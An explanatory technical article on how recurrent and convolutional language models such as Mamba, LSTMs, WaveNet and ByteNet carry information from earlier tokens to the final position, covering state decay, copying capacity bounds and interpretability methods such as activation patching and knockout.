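# How information from earlier tokens reaches the final position in recurrent and convolutional language models

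## How an earlier token can affect a later one

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token of the prompt has a position, counted from the left, and at every position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the embedding, a learned code for that token alone, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors it receives and adds it to the vector at each position. At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

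The model predicts the next token from just one of these vectors, the one at the final position, which is the position of the prompt's last token. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the final position holds "in", which does not favour Rome over Paris. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a model that processed each position separately could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". To predict "Rome", the model has to bring information about the Colosseum to the final position. Token mixing, which some papers call cross-talk, is any operation that makes the vector at one position depend on tokens at other positions.

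Transformers, the most common kind of language model, use attention to move information between positions. At each position, an attention layer compares a query from that position with a key from each earlier one, and gives the earlier positions with better matches more weight. It then adds up the value vectors from the earlier positions, each multiplied by its weight. All the earlier keys and values stay in memory, so the final position can read from any earlier token in one step, no matter how far back it is.

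Recurrent and convolutional layers don't give each position direct access to every earlier token, as attention does. A convolution combines each token with a few neighbours. A recurrent layer reads the text from left to right and updates a fixed-size state at every token, so a later position can only get information from an earlier token if that state has kept it. Gu and Dao (2023) explain in *Mamba* that attention is effective but takes a lot of compute because it does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model takes less compute but is limited by how well its state compresses the context. Every layer of their Mamba model has both a short convolution and a recurrent state, so one layer is enough to show how both work.

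### Two routes through a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer multiplies the normalised residual stream at each position by a learned matrix. This input projection produces a wider vector, twice as wide in Gu and Dao's models, whose entries are called channels. A second projection of the same input produces another vector of the same width, which the layer later uses for the gate.

Next comes the short convolution. Write x_t for the value of one channel at position t. The convolution replaces it with a weighted sum of the current value and the three before it:

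c_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_(t-1) + w_2 x_(t-2) + w_3 x_(t-3)

The four learned weights stay the same whatever the text is. They differ from channel to channel, so some channels can pass the current token along while others pass the one before it. This is the first of the layer's two routes between tokens, and it reaches at most three positions back, though a stack of layers reaches further. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found that the weight on x_(t-3) is always zero in mamba-370m, a version with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which limits the reach of each layer's route to two positions. They suspect a bug in the training code.

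After the sum, the layer applies a fixed function called SiLU, which multiplies its input u by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with u. Large positive values stay almost unchanged, and large negative values become close to zero. The equations below also use c_t for the value after this step.

The second route is the state space model, or SSM. Each channel has its own recurrent state h_t, a short list of numbers, and the layer updates and reads it like this:

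h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t c_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how the current input enters the state, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. The full model also adds a multiple of c_t directly to y_t, but this term bypasses the state and the simple formula omits it. The layer then gates y_t by multiplying it, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the vector it had set aside. Finally, an output projection brings the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream.

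Of these steps, only the convolution and the SSM involve more than one position. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) attributes local dependencies to the convolution and long-range ones to the state. The projections, the SiLU and the gate all work on one position at a time. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* describes these two kinds of step as communication between tokens and computation within a token. In any layer after the first, however, the vector at a position may already contain information from other tokens, because earlier layers put it there. This matters for almost every experiment on these models. If an experiment shows layer 20 carrying something from position 5 to position 12, it shows where layer 20 picked up the information, but not which token it first came from.

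Mamba differed from earlier SSMs in that A_t, B_t and C_t vary with the text. In the first version of Mamba, the layer computes all three from the convolved input. It computes A_t and B_t using a step size Δ_t, a positive number that it recalculates at each token. For each entry of the state, A_t equals exp(Δ_t a), where a is a learned negative constant, so A_t always lies between 0 and 1. With a = -1, a step size of about 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. B_t grows in proportion to Δ_t. A large step therefore clears the state and writes the current token into it, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged.

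Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number per state, the update reduces to the gate of an older kind of recurrent network:

h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t c_t

Here g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. A filler word can have a g_t near 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. At the start of an unrelated document, g_t can be near 1, which removes almost all the information from earlier tokens.

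Later models in the Mamba family keep the same recurrence, according to *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026). Mamba-2 ties it more closely to attention. Mamba-3 changes the rule that turns the step size into A_t and B_t, and allows complex numbers in the dynamics. The short convolution is older than Mamba. The blog post *Mamba-3 Part 1* traces it to the "shift SSM" in H3 and the "token shift" in RWKV-4, and describes it as a core component of most well-performing linear models today.

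### What one token contributes to another

Because the state update is linear, one can write out exactly what each convolved input adds to each later output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, do it by starting from an empty state and substituting:

h_1 = B_1 c_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 c_1 + B_2 c_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 c_1 + A_3 B_2 c_2 + B_3 c_3

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by its own A and then adds its own term. Reading out at position i multiplies by C_i, so the contribution of position j to position i is

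C_i (A_i ... A_(j+1)) B_j c_j

and the factor in front of c_j, call it α_(i,j), plays the part of an attention weight. B_j resembles a key and C_i a query. Ali and colleagues call the full table of these factors hidden attention; "implicit attention" is another name for it.

The resemblance has limits. A transformer's softmax makes its attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1, whereas Mamba's weights can be negative and can sum to anything. Each of Mamba's weights also contains the product of decays, which depends on every token between j and i. With a decay of 0.9 per token, about 12% of a signal is left after twenty tokens; with 0.99, about 82% is left. A single token in between with a large step size can cut the product to almost zero. Mamba also has far more weights to examine, since each channel has its own table. Ali and colleagues estimate that it has roughly a hundred times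 as many tables as a transformer, multiplied again by the number of entries in each state.

This example shows how the two routes combine. Suppose a single channel carries a signal of 1 at token 1 and 0 at every other token. Let the decay be 0.9 at every token, let B and C be 1, and leave out the SiLU. In one case, the convolution passes only the previous token (w_1 = 1 and the other weights are 0). In the other, it passes only the current token (w_0 = 1 and the other weights are 0).

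| Position | Signal x_t | c_t with the shift | State with the shift | State without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

With the shift, token 1's signal enters the state one token late, at position 2, so it decays twice before position 4 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of it remains. Without the shift, it decays three times and 0.729 remains. This small difference in size matters less than the change in which weight carries the signal. With the shift, α_(4,2) carries token 1's signal to position 4, while α_(4,1) multiplies zero. This pattern is called a shifted write, and trained models have it.

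In a real model, the convolution usually mixes several tokens, so token j contributes to c_j, c_(j+1), c_(j+2) and c_(j+3), and can reach position i along as many as four paths. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, tried to sum these paths into one total for each pair of tokens. SiLU prevents an exact split because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76, but applying it to each 1 separately gives 0.73 twice, or 1.46 in total. The remaining 0.3 can't be attributed to either token alone. Pitorro and Treviso's main method applies SiLU to each part separately and accepts the error, which was the smallest among the approximations they tried. They also trained a variant of Mamba without the SiLU, for which the split is exact, and report that it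 performed its tasks equally well. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) instead includes the convolution, the activation and the gate in the attention table, whereas Ali and colleagues' formula covers only the SSM.

Even a perfect table would describe only one prompt, because A, B and C depend on the text. Changing a token changes the weights as well as the values they multiply. If "Louvre" replaces "Colosseum", the model may store something different, store it more strongly, or erase more of what came before. Because the layer computes these parameters from the convolved input, the tokens just before a position also affect what the layer writes, keeps and reads there.

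### Finding out what the model uses

The equations determine which routes exist, but experiments are needed to find out which ones a trained model relies on for a given prediction. Researchers can look for the earlier token's information in the model's internal vectors, though this may not settle the question. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as a name, from these vectors. A similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely a token's contribution still resembles the state many tokens later.

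Probes and cosine similarity can both detect information that plays no part in the output. Suppose a state has two entries, 0.81 and 0.3, the first of which holds a name, and C_i is (0, 1). The readout is 0.3, which does not contain the name. A probe on the state would still recover the name easily, and the cosine between the state and the name's contribution is 0.94. A flexible probe may also perform computation that the model never does. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, note that this can lead researchers to overestimate what a model knows. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used cosine plots to get a first idea of where names sit in the state, but warned that such plots are not causal.

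To show that a model uses some piece of information, one has to change something inside the model and watch the output. The crudest change is zero ablation, which sets an activation (any internal number or vector) to zero. If the model still answers correctly, either the activation was not needed or something else made up for its loss. If the model answers incorrectly, the cause may not be the loss of relevant information. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a layer can malfunction simply because its input is unlike any vector it received in training. Zeroing also removes everything the activation holds, which in the Colosseum prompt may include the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, and the fact that it asks for a place. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many texts, is a little less disruptive but no more selective.

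Resample ablation, also called patching, is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the second, corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs the first, clean prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved version. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Information the prompts share stays in place, so the experiment doesn't measure how the model handles English or questions about places.

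The experimenter can also paste clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and pasting clean ones into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two layers each deliver the landmark to the final position, and either is enough. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back the answer "Rome". If the model needs both layers together, the pattern reverses. In transformers, components that normally play no part in a task do sometimes take over when others fail. These backups tend to be partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

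All of this needs a measure of how far the output has moved. The model gives each possible next token a score, its logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus that of the answer to the corrupted prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it, and so do Heimersheim and Nanda, for whom its great merit is that it adds up roughly in step with what each layer adds to the residual stream. Probability does not: the same 2 points of logit can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rescale the logit difference so that different prompts are comparable:

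normalised logit difference = (patched - corrupted) / |clean - corrupted|

Suppose Rome leads Paris by 4 in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run. If a patch leaves Rome ahead by 1, the score is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the patched model behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and 0 means that it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a patched difference of -3 gives about -0.17. The denominator is an absolute value because the model gets some prompts wrong even in the clean run, and without the bars a higher score on those prompts would mean a worse answer.

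The measure can mislead when a patch only damages the model. If the damaged model has no preference between the two cities, the difference is 0 and the score is 0.33. This looks like a transfer of two thirds of the information about the landmark, even though no such transfer happened. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to guard against this.

Patching a layer's output changes the input to every later layer. Finding out which later layer matters requires path patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced this method in 2022 for a circuit in the transformer GPT-2, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to arbitrary sets of paths. Path patching relies on the residual stream being a sum. Layer j's input contains layer i's output as one term, so the experimenter can subtract that term and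 add the corrupted version for layer j only.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the idea on a network of two layers, f_0 and f_1, whose output is f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x. If f_0 doubles its input and f_1 triples its own, with x = 1 in the clean run and x = 0 in the corrupted one, the clean output is 12. Corrupting f_0 everywhere lowers the output to 4. Corrupting only what f_1 receives from f_0 gives 6, and corrupting only what f_0 sends directly to the output gives 10. So f_0 accounts for 8 of the clean output, and 6 of that 8 passes through f_1.

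Knockout tests the effect of positions instead of layers, by setting the influence of one position on another to zero within chosen layers. Geva and colleagues devised it in 2023 for transformers, where it amounts to deleting an attention weight. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted it to Mamba in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* by setting α_(i,j) to zero, usually in nine neighbouring layers at once. This blocks information less completely in Mamba than in a transformer. In the worked example with the shift, deleting α_(4,1) would have no effect, because token 1's signal reaches position 4 through α_(4,2). Information can also pass from j to an intermediate position in one layer and from there to i in the next.

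Sharma and colleagues judged that the convolution and the non-linearity after it made it too difficult to block information flow between just two tokens, so they used a less precise method. They replaced a token's vector just before the convolution with an average taken over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. This stops that layer from passing anything specific about the token to any later position, including through a shifted write. But the change affects every position after the token, not just the final one, so a fall in the right answer's probability does not show that the final position was the one that needed the information.

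## Agreement, translation and copying through a fixed-size state

When a recurrent state is the only long-range link between positions, information about an earlier token can fail to reach the final position for three reasons. The state may have too little capacity for everything the task requires. The information may decay because the layer shrinks the old state at each new token. Or training may not have produced weights that store the information the task needs, even though the state has enough capacity and retains its contents well.

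All three causes lead to the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires a controlled change. If the state is too small, a larger one should help. If information decays, accuracy should fall with distance even when the amount to remember stays the same. If the model never learned to store the information, training the same architecture differently should help. Researchers encountered these problems years before Mamba, in networks that tracked grammar or translated sentences.

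### One bit from the subject to the verb

In "The boys near the car greet the guy", the nearest noun before the verb, "car", is singular. To predict "greet" rather than "greets", a model must have kept the fact that "boys" is plural. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, traced this single bit of information through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network common in language models before transformers.

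Each unit of an LSTM keeps one number, m_t, and updates it at every word:

m_t = f_t m_(t-1) + i_t n_t

r_t = o_t tanh(m_t)

Here n_t is a new value between -1 and 1, and r_t is the unit's output. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old number stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new value enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result other units receive. All three gates lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate plays the role of A_t in Mamba, and the input gate plays the role of B_t. But an LSTM computes its gates from both the current input and the outputs of all the layer's units at the previous word, so one unit can open or close the gates of another.

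The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues built test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of template and grammatical number, and counted how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. They then repeated the tests with each unit set to zero in turn. Zeroing either of two units in the second layer, 776 or 988, had an unusually large effect on accuracy.

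| Start of the sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 carries plural subjects and unit 988 carries singular ones. Zero ablation is crude, but general damage to the network is unlikely to produce such a selective pattern. The gates help explain this pattern. At a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the unit stores a negative value. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value remains almost unchanged through "near the cars", and the output gate opens just before the verb. At a plural subject, the unit stores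 much less, so zeroing it removes little.

These gates have to open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues looked for "syntax units", whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each point in a sentence. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, and are far stronger than almost all other connections to those gates. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), also describes the syntax units as controlling when the number units store and release their information. The evidence for this control is less direct than the evidence for what the number units do. Zeroing the syntax units as a group reduced accuracy on most of the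 sentence types with an intervening noun, but this does not test the path from unit 1150 to the gates separately.

The model also has a simpler mechanism, in which ten other units in the second layer store the grammatical number of the most recent noun, whatever its role in the sentence. These short-range units are enough for "The boy greets", so removing unit 776 or 988 does no harm there. When the intact model chooses the wrong verb form, the long-range units usually still store the right number, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfere. If so, the subject's number does reach the final position in these cases, but a competing signal outweighs it.

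### A whole sentence in one vector

The state has to carry only one bit for agreement, but nearly everything in the sentence for translation. In 2014, several groups built translation systems from two recurrent networks: an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The decoder's only information about the source was the encoder's last state.

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that such a system did much worse on long sentences. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Translating from English to French, their system scored 13.9 on the whole test set but 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words. Moses, a conventional phrase-by-phrase system, scored 33.3 and 32.0 on the same two sets, so the shorter sentences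 were not simply easier to translate.

Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation for why scores fell on longer sentences was that a vector of 1,000 numbers might not hold a long, complicated sentence. But they had also tried an encoder with a very different design and 2,000 units, and its scores fell with length too. This made them suspect the decoder, which had the same design in both systems. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) also describes a problem with training. Translation became difficult above about 20 words, particularly for sentences longer than any in the training data, and the available corpora contained few long sentences. The paper's remedy was to split long sentences into clauses and translate each separately.

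Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a four-layer LSTM whose last state contained 8,000 numbers. Feeding in the source sentence backwards while leaving the translation in its normal order raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, a large improvement. The system handled long sentences well.

Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in the same word order. Normally, each source word comes ten steps before its counterpart. With the source reversed, the first word and its translation are one step apart, the second pair three steps, and the last pair nineteen. The average is still ten, but some distances are now very short. Sutskever and colleagues cannot fully explain why reversing the source improves translation, but they believe these short distances make training easier. Training passes an error signal back from the output to the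 words that influenced it, and the connection between a word and its translation is easier to learn when the signal travels a short distance.

Sutskever and colleagues had expected that reversing the source sentence would improve predictions early in the translation and worsen later ones. Instead, the models trained on reversed sentences did much better on long sentences, which suggests that they had learned to make better use of their state. Capacity cannot explain the gain, because the same 8,000 numbers still have to hold the same sentence. Decay is not a good explanation either, since reversal lengthens as many distances between source words and their translations as it shortens.

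*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single vector with one vector for each source word. For every word of the translation, the decoder computes a new set of weights and takes a weighted sum of these vectors. This was an early form of the attention that transformers use. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and scores no longer fell as sentences got longer, even at 50 words or more.

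The model without attention accurately translated the first half of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", but then made the decision depend on someone's state of health. Longer training sentences helped this model too. With a state of the same size, it scored 13.9 after training on sentences of up to 30 words and 17.8 after training on up to 50, so capacity was not its only problem. With attention, the memory grows with the sentence, information about a word no longer has to pass through a long series of updates, and the training signal reaches each source word directly. Because attention makes all three changes at once, its success does not show which of the three problems mattered most.

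### How many strings a state can hold

Copying a random string can show exactly when a state is too small, unlike translation, because the string has a known number of bits and the meaning of a sentence doesn't. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) consider any model whose state takes one of |S| possible values. One rule computes the next state from the current state and the new token, and another computes the output from the state. The definition covers both LSTMs and Mamba, and it sets no limit on the number of weights or the amount of computation. The model reads L random tokens from an alphabet of size D, followed by a marker, and must then reproduce the string.

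After the marker, the model receives no new information, because every token it reads is one that it has just produced. The state at the marker therefore determines the entire output. With |S| possible states, the model has at most |S| possible outputs, and each output is the correct copy of only one string. Since there are D^L equally likely strings, the share that it copies correctly is at most |S| / D^L:

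error ≥ 1 - |S| / D^L

For example, there are eight strings of three letters over a two-letter alphabet. A two-bit state has four possible values, so the model gets at least half of the strings wrong. There are sixteen strings of four letters over the same alphabet, and the model gets at least three quarters of them wrong.

To copy every string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D, the state needs at least L log2(D) bits. A random letter from an alphabet of 26 takes about 4.7 bits, so 300 letters take about 1,410. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens, the figure that Jelassi and colleagues give. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens and needs fewer bits.

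The same counting argument applies to looking things up. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a task in which a key's value depends on the context, as the currency in use depends on the country. To recall every entry of such a table, a model needs a state that grows in proportion to the number of entries. Transformers also need memory, but their memory grows with the length of the input. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and producing the token that followed them.

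Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. An LSTM of 40 million parameters did not learn the task at all. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, all the models eventually copied strings of that length perfectly. As strings grew beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. One transformer with a special position encoding was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

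The theorem does not explain these failures. The Mamba model had 24 layers and a width of 1,024, with 32 state entries per channel. If it had twice as many channels as its width, as in Gu and Dao's models, its states held about 1.6 million numbers in total. Even at one bit per number, that is over a thousand times the storage that 300 letters require. Jelassi and colleagues warn that a model with enough room for the text may not learn to store it.

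Another test varied how much the model had to remember. The model saw a string and a short sequence from it, and had to produce the letters that followed that sequence in the string. When the string came first, the model had to store all of it, but when the sequence came first, the model could store just the sequence and ignore everything that did not match. After training on strings of up to 30 letters, the recurrent models did poorly on longer strings when the string came first and perfectly when the sequence came first. They could evidently carry a short sequence across a long string, so distance alone did not cause the poor results.

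Models trained on ordinary text showed a similar weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, by asking each model for a phone number from a list in the prompt. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. The Mamba models also copied natural passages less accurately than the transformers, and their accuracy fell more when the words were shuffled. Even the largest Mamba copied none of the 300-token shuffled passages correctly. Shuffling makes text harder to compress, so the state has to hold more information.

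### Decay over distance

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that a token's influence within a Mamba layer falls at least exponentially with distance, because the decay factors from each step multiply. They define influence as the derivative of the output with respect to the earlier token's input. The largest decay factor in the layer, A_max, sets the rate.

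Under the theorem, the loss can be fast or slow. If every factor is 0.99, about 0.004% of a signal remains after 1,000 tokens, but if every factor is 0.9999, 90% remains. Wang and colleagues measured trained Mamba models of several sizes and found a steady exponential fall. The fall was already present before training, so the training text is not its only cause.

They also hid a false statement in a long document and asked a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters to retrieve it. The model did well when the statement was near the end and worse when it was near the beginning. This suggests decay, because the statement's position can change while the document's length, and so the amount of text to store, stays the same. But a full state could produce a similar pattern if the model discarded the oldest text to make room.

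In an experiment with images, Mamba's output at the final position relied much more on the last pixels than on the first. Wang and colleagues turned small pictures into sequences of 1,024 pixels and trained models to classify them from a token placed at the end. Mamba got 67.4% right. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut this to 12.6%, but noise in the first 32 only reduced it to 65.8%. A transformer trained on the same task lost more accuracy from noise at the beginning than from noise at the end.

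More layers can help a model use information from further back. When Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models on longer texts, performance improved with depth at first but fell in models with 64 or 72 layers. They attribute the decline to over-smoothing, in which the vectors at different positions become too similar to tell apart.

Slower decay preserves older tokens but worsens over-smoothing, which blurs the differences between positions. Suppose a state keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new input, and the inputs alternate between 1 and -1. The state ends up alternating between about 0.05 and -0.05, so inputs that differ by 2 produce states that differ by only about 0.1. If the state instead keeps 10% and adds 90%, the states differ by about 1.6, but almost nothing of an input is left after five tokens.

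Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on this smoothing, but it guarantees very little for long texts. With a smallest decay factor of 0.9 and 100 tokens, it guarantees that differences shrink by only about 0.003%. Their measurements are stronger evidence. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, the vectors became more alike in deeper layers, and faster than in a transformer of the same size.

Their remedy, which they call polarization, fixes two entries of A_t in every channel's state. One is always 1, so that part of the state never decays, and the other is always 0, so that part holds only the current input. The model learns the remaining entries. Das and Zhu explain in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models* that without both fixed entries, the learned decay values collapse into a narrow range, which leaves the model with too few timescales. Wang and colleagues tested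 polarization on associative recall, in which the model reads key-value pairs and must give the value that belonged to a repeated key.

| Fixed entries | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4% | 81.8% | 36.0% |
| None | 4 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 33.5% |
| One at 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 56.4% |
| One at 0 | 2 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| One at 0 | 4 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
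| Both | 2 | 99.2% | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| Both | 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 81.6% |

The state is the same size in every row, so a larger state does not explain the improvement. The entry fixed at 1 helps even with two layers, while the entry fixed at 0 helps only with four, which is consistent with it counteracting a problem that builds up with depth. However, these are small models on an artificial task. An entry that never decays also accumulates everything it receives and cannot discard any of it, so old tokens become hard to separate again in a long text.

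### Capacity that training leaves unused

Two later papers argue that the copying experiments underestimated recurrent models. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed only the initial weights. They set the decay factors close to 1, so that information about early tokens persists in the state from the start of training. They also made the weights that produce B_t and C_t similar, so a later token that resembles an earlier one tends to read out what the earlier one wrote to the state.

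With these starting weights, a Mamba-2 model with a state size of 32 copied about as well as one with a state size of 512 and the usual weights, a sixteenfold improvement in its use of capacity. The new weights also let models fit strings of about 4,000 tokens, whereas models with the usual weights struggled to learn strings of 1,000. In the original Mamba, the slower decay accounted for nearly all the benefit. This suggests that decay also causes learning to fail. The error signal that trains the model passes back through the same product of decays, so a model whose state decays quickly at the start of training gets little signal about what it should have kept.

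Training on ordinary text can have a similar effect. Trockman and colleagues took a trained Mamba with 48 layers and used the weights of one layer at a time as the starting weights for every layer of a new, smaller model. Weights from a few layers, particularly layer 31, made copying much easier to learn. Layer 31 had almost no decay and similar weights for B_t and C_t, much like the starting weights Trockman and colleagues had designed by hand.

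*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) identifies the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, as a factor in whether models learn recall. In more than 3,000 training runs, transformers learned recall over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only within a narrow one. Earlier comparisons had tried only a few widely spaced values and could have missed that narrow range. Copying was sensitive to the learning rate in the same way. DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose update does not simply shrink the old state, learned recall about as reliably as a transformer, which again links decay to difficulty in training.

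The shape of the model also mattered. A Mamba with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the shape Jelassi and colleagues had used, copied 16% of strings correctly. A Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 had the same number of parameters, about 150 million, and copied every string correctly. If both had the same number of state entries per channel, the 24-layer model had about 45% more state in total, but each layer of the 12-layer model had a state about 38% larger. If copying happens mostly in one layer, the size of that layer's state may matter more than the total.

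A state with too few bits will fail whatever its weights are, so the theorem holds however well the model is trained. But better training can fix some failures to copy or retrieve, so such a failure is poor evidence that the state is full. In another case, a training curriculum was enough to fix a recurrent model's retrieval among distractors. Copying beyond the training length remained difficult. With Trockman and colleagues' starting weights, Mamba-2 could copy strings about twice as long as those it had trained on, but not strings many times longer.

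## Language models built from convolutions

A language model can also move information between positions using only convolutions, with no recurrent state. Tokens then don't have to share one running state, but each layer can reach back only a fixed distance. A convolution of width k combines the vector at a position with the k - 1 vectors before it, so vectors further back have no effect on that layer's output at that position.

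### How far a stack of convolutions reaches

With width 4, the final position depends on four tokens after the first layer. The second layer combines four of the first layer's vectors, and the earliest of these depends on tokens up to three positions further back, so the final position now depends on seven tokens. Each further layer adds three. L layers of width k therefore reach

1 + L(k - 1)

positions, counting the final one. A stack of 48 layers of width 4, as in mamba-370m, reaches 145 positions. Because the fourth weight in that model is always zero, its actual reach is only 97. If a name is 200 tokens back, mamba-370m's convolutions can't bring it to the final position without help from a recurrent state.

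Stacks of short convolutions also have limited memory. During text generation, each layer needs to keep only its last k - 1 inputs, so Jelassi and colleagues' counting argument about copying applies to these models too.

Dilation makes the reach much longer. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the positions it combines: with width 2 and dilation d, it combines the current position with the one d positions back. van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, used dilation to generate raw audio, which has at least 16,000 samples per second. A sound from a tenth of a second ago is already 1,600 positions away. For layers with dilations d_1 to d_L, the reach is

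1 + (k - 1)(d_1 + ... + d_L)

WaveNet doubles the dilation at each layer, from 1 to 512. The dilations of these ten layers add up to 1,023, so with filters of width 2 the stack reaches 1,024 positions, including the current one. Ten ordinary layers of the same width would reach 11, and matching the dilated stack would take 1,023 of them. The reach grows exponentially with depth while the dilation keeps doubling. After 512, WaveNet starts again from 1, and each repeat of the series adds another 1,023 positions.

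The shifts in different layers add up to the distance a token's information has to travel. With dilations of 1, 2 and 4, information from five positions back moves one position in the first layer, stays in place in the second, and moves four positions in the third.

*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to text in ByteNet, a character-level model. Its 30 convolutions of width 3 go through the dilations 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 six times. The formula gives a reach of 373 characters, though Kalchbrenner and colleagues state 315. Without dilation, the reach would be 61. ByteNet predicted characters in Wikipedia text better than the LSTMs they compared it with.

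Kalchbrenner and colleagues also wanted to make long-range connections easier to learn than in a recurrent network. In ByteNet, the number of steps the training signal takes between two tokens depends on the depth of the network and hardly at all on how far apart the tokens are.

### Reach and actual influence

A token within reach may still have almost no influence on the prediction. Suppose each layer of an ordinary stack adds the vector from the previous position to the residual stream. At each layer, information can stay in place or move forward one position. After ten layers, 1,024 paths lead to the final position. Only one starts ten positions back, because it has to move at every layer. By comparison, 252 start five positions back, and 89% start three to seven positions back.

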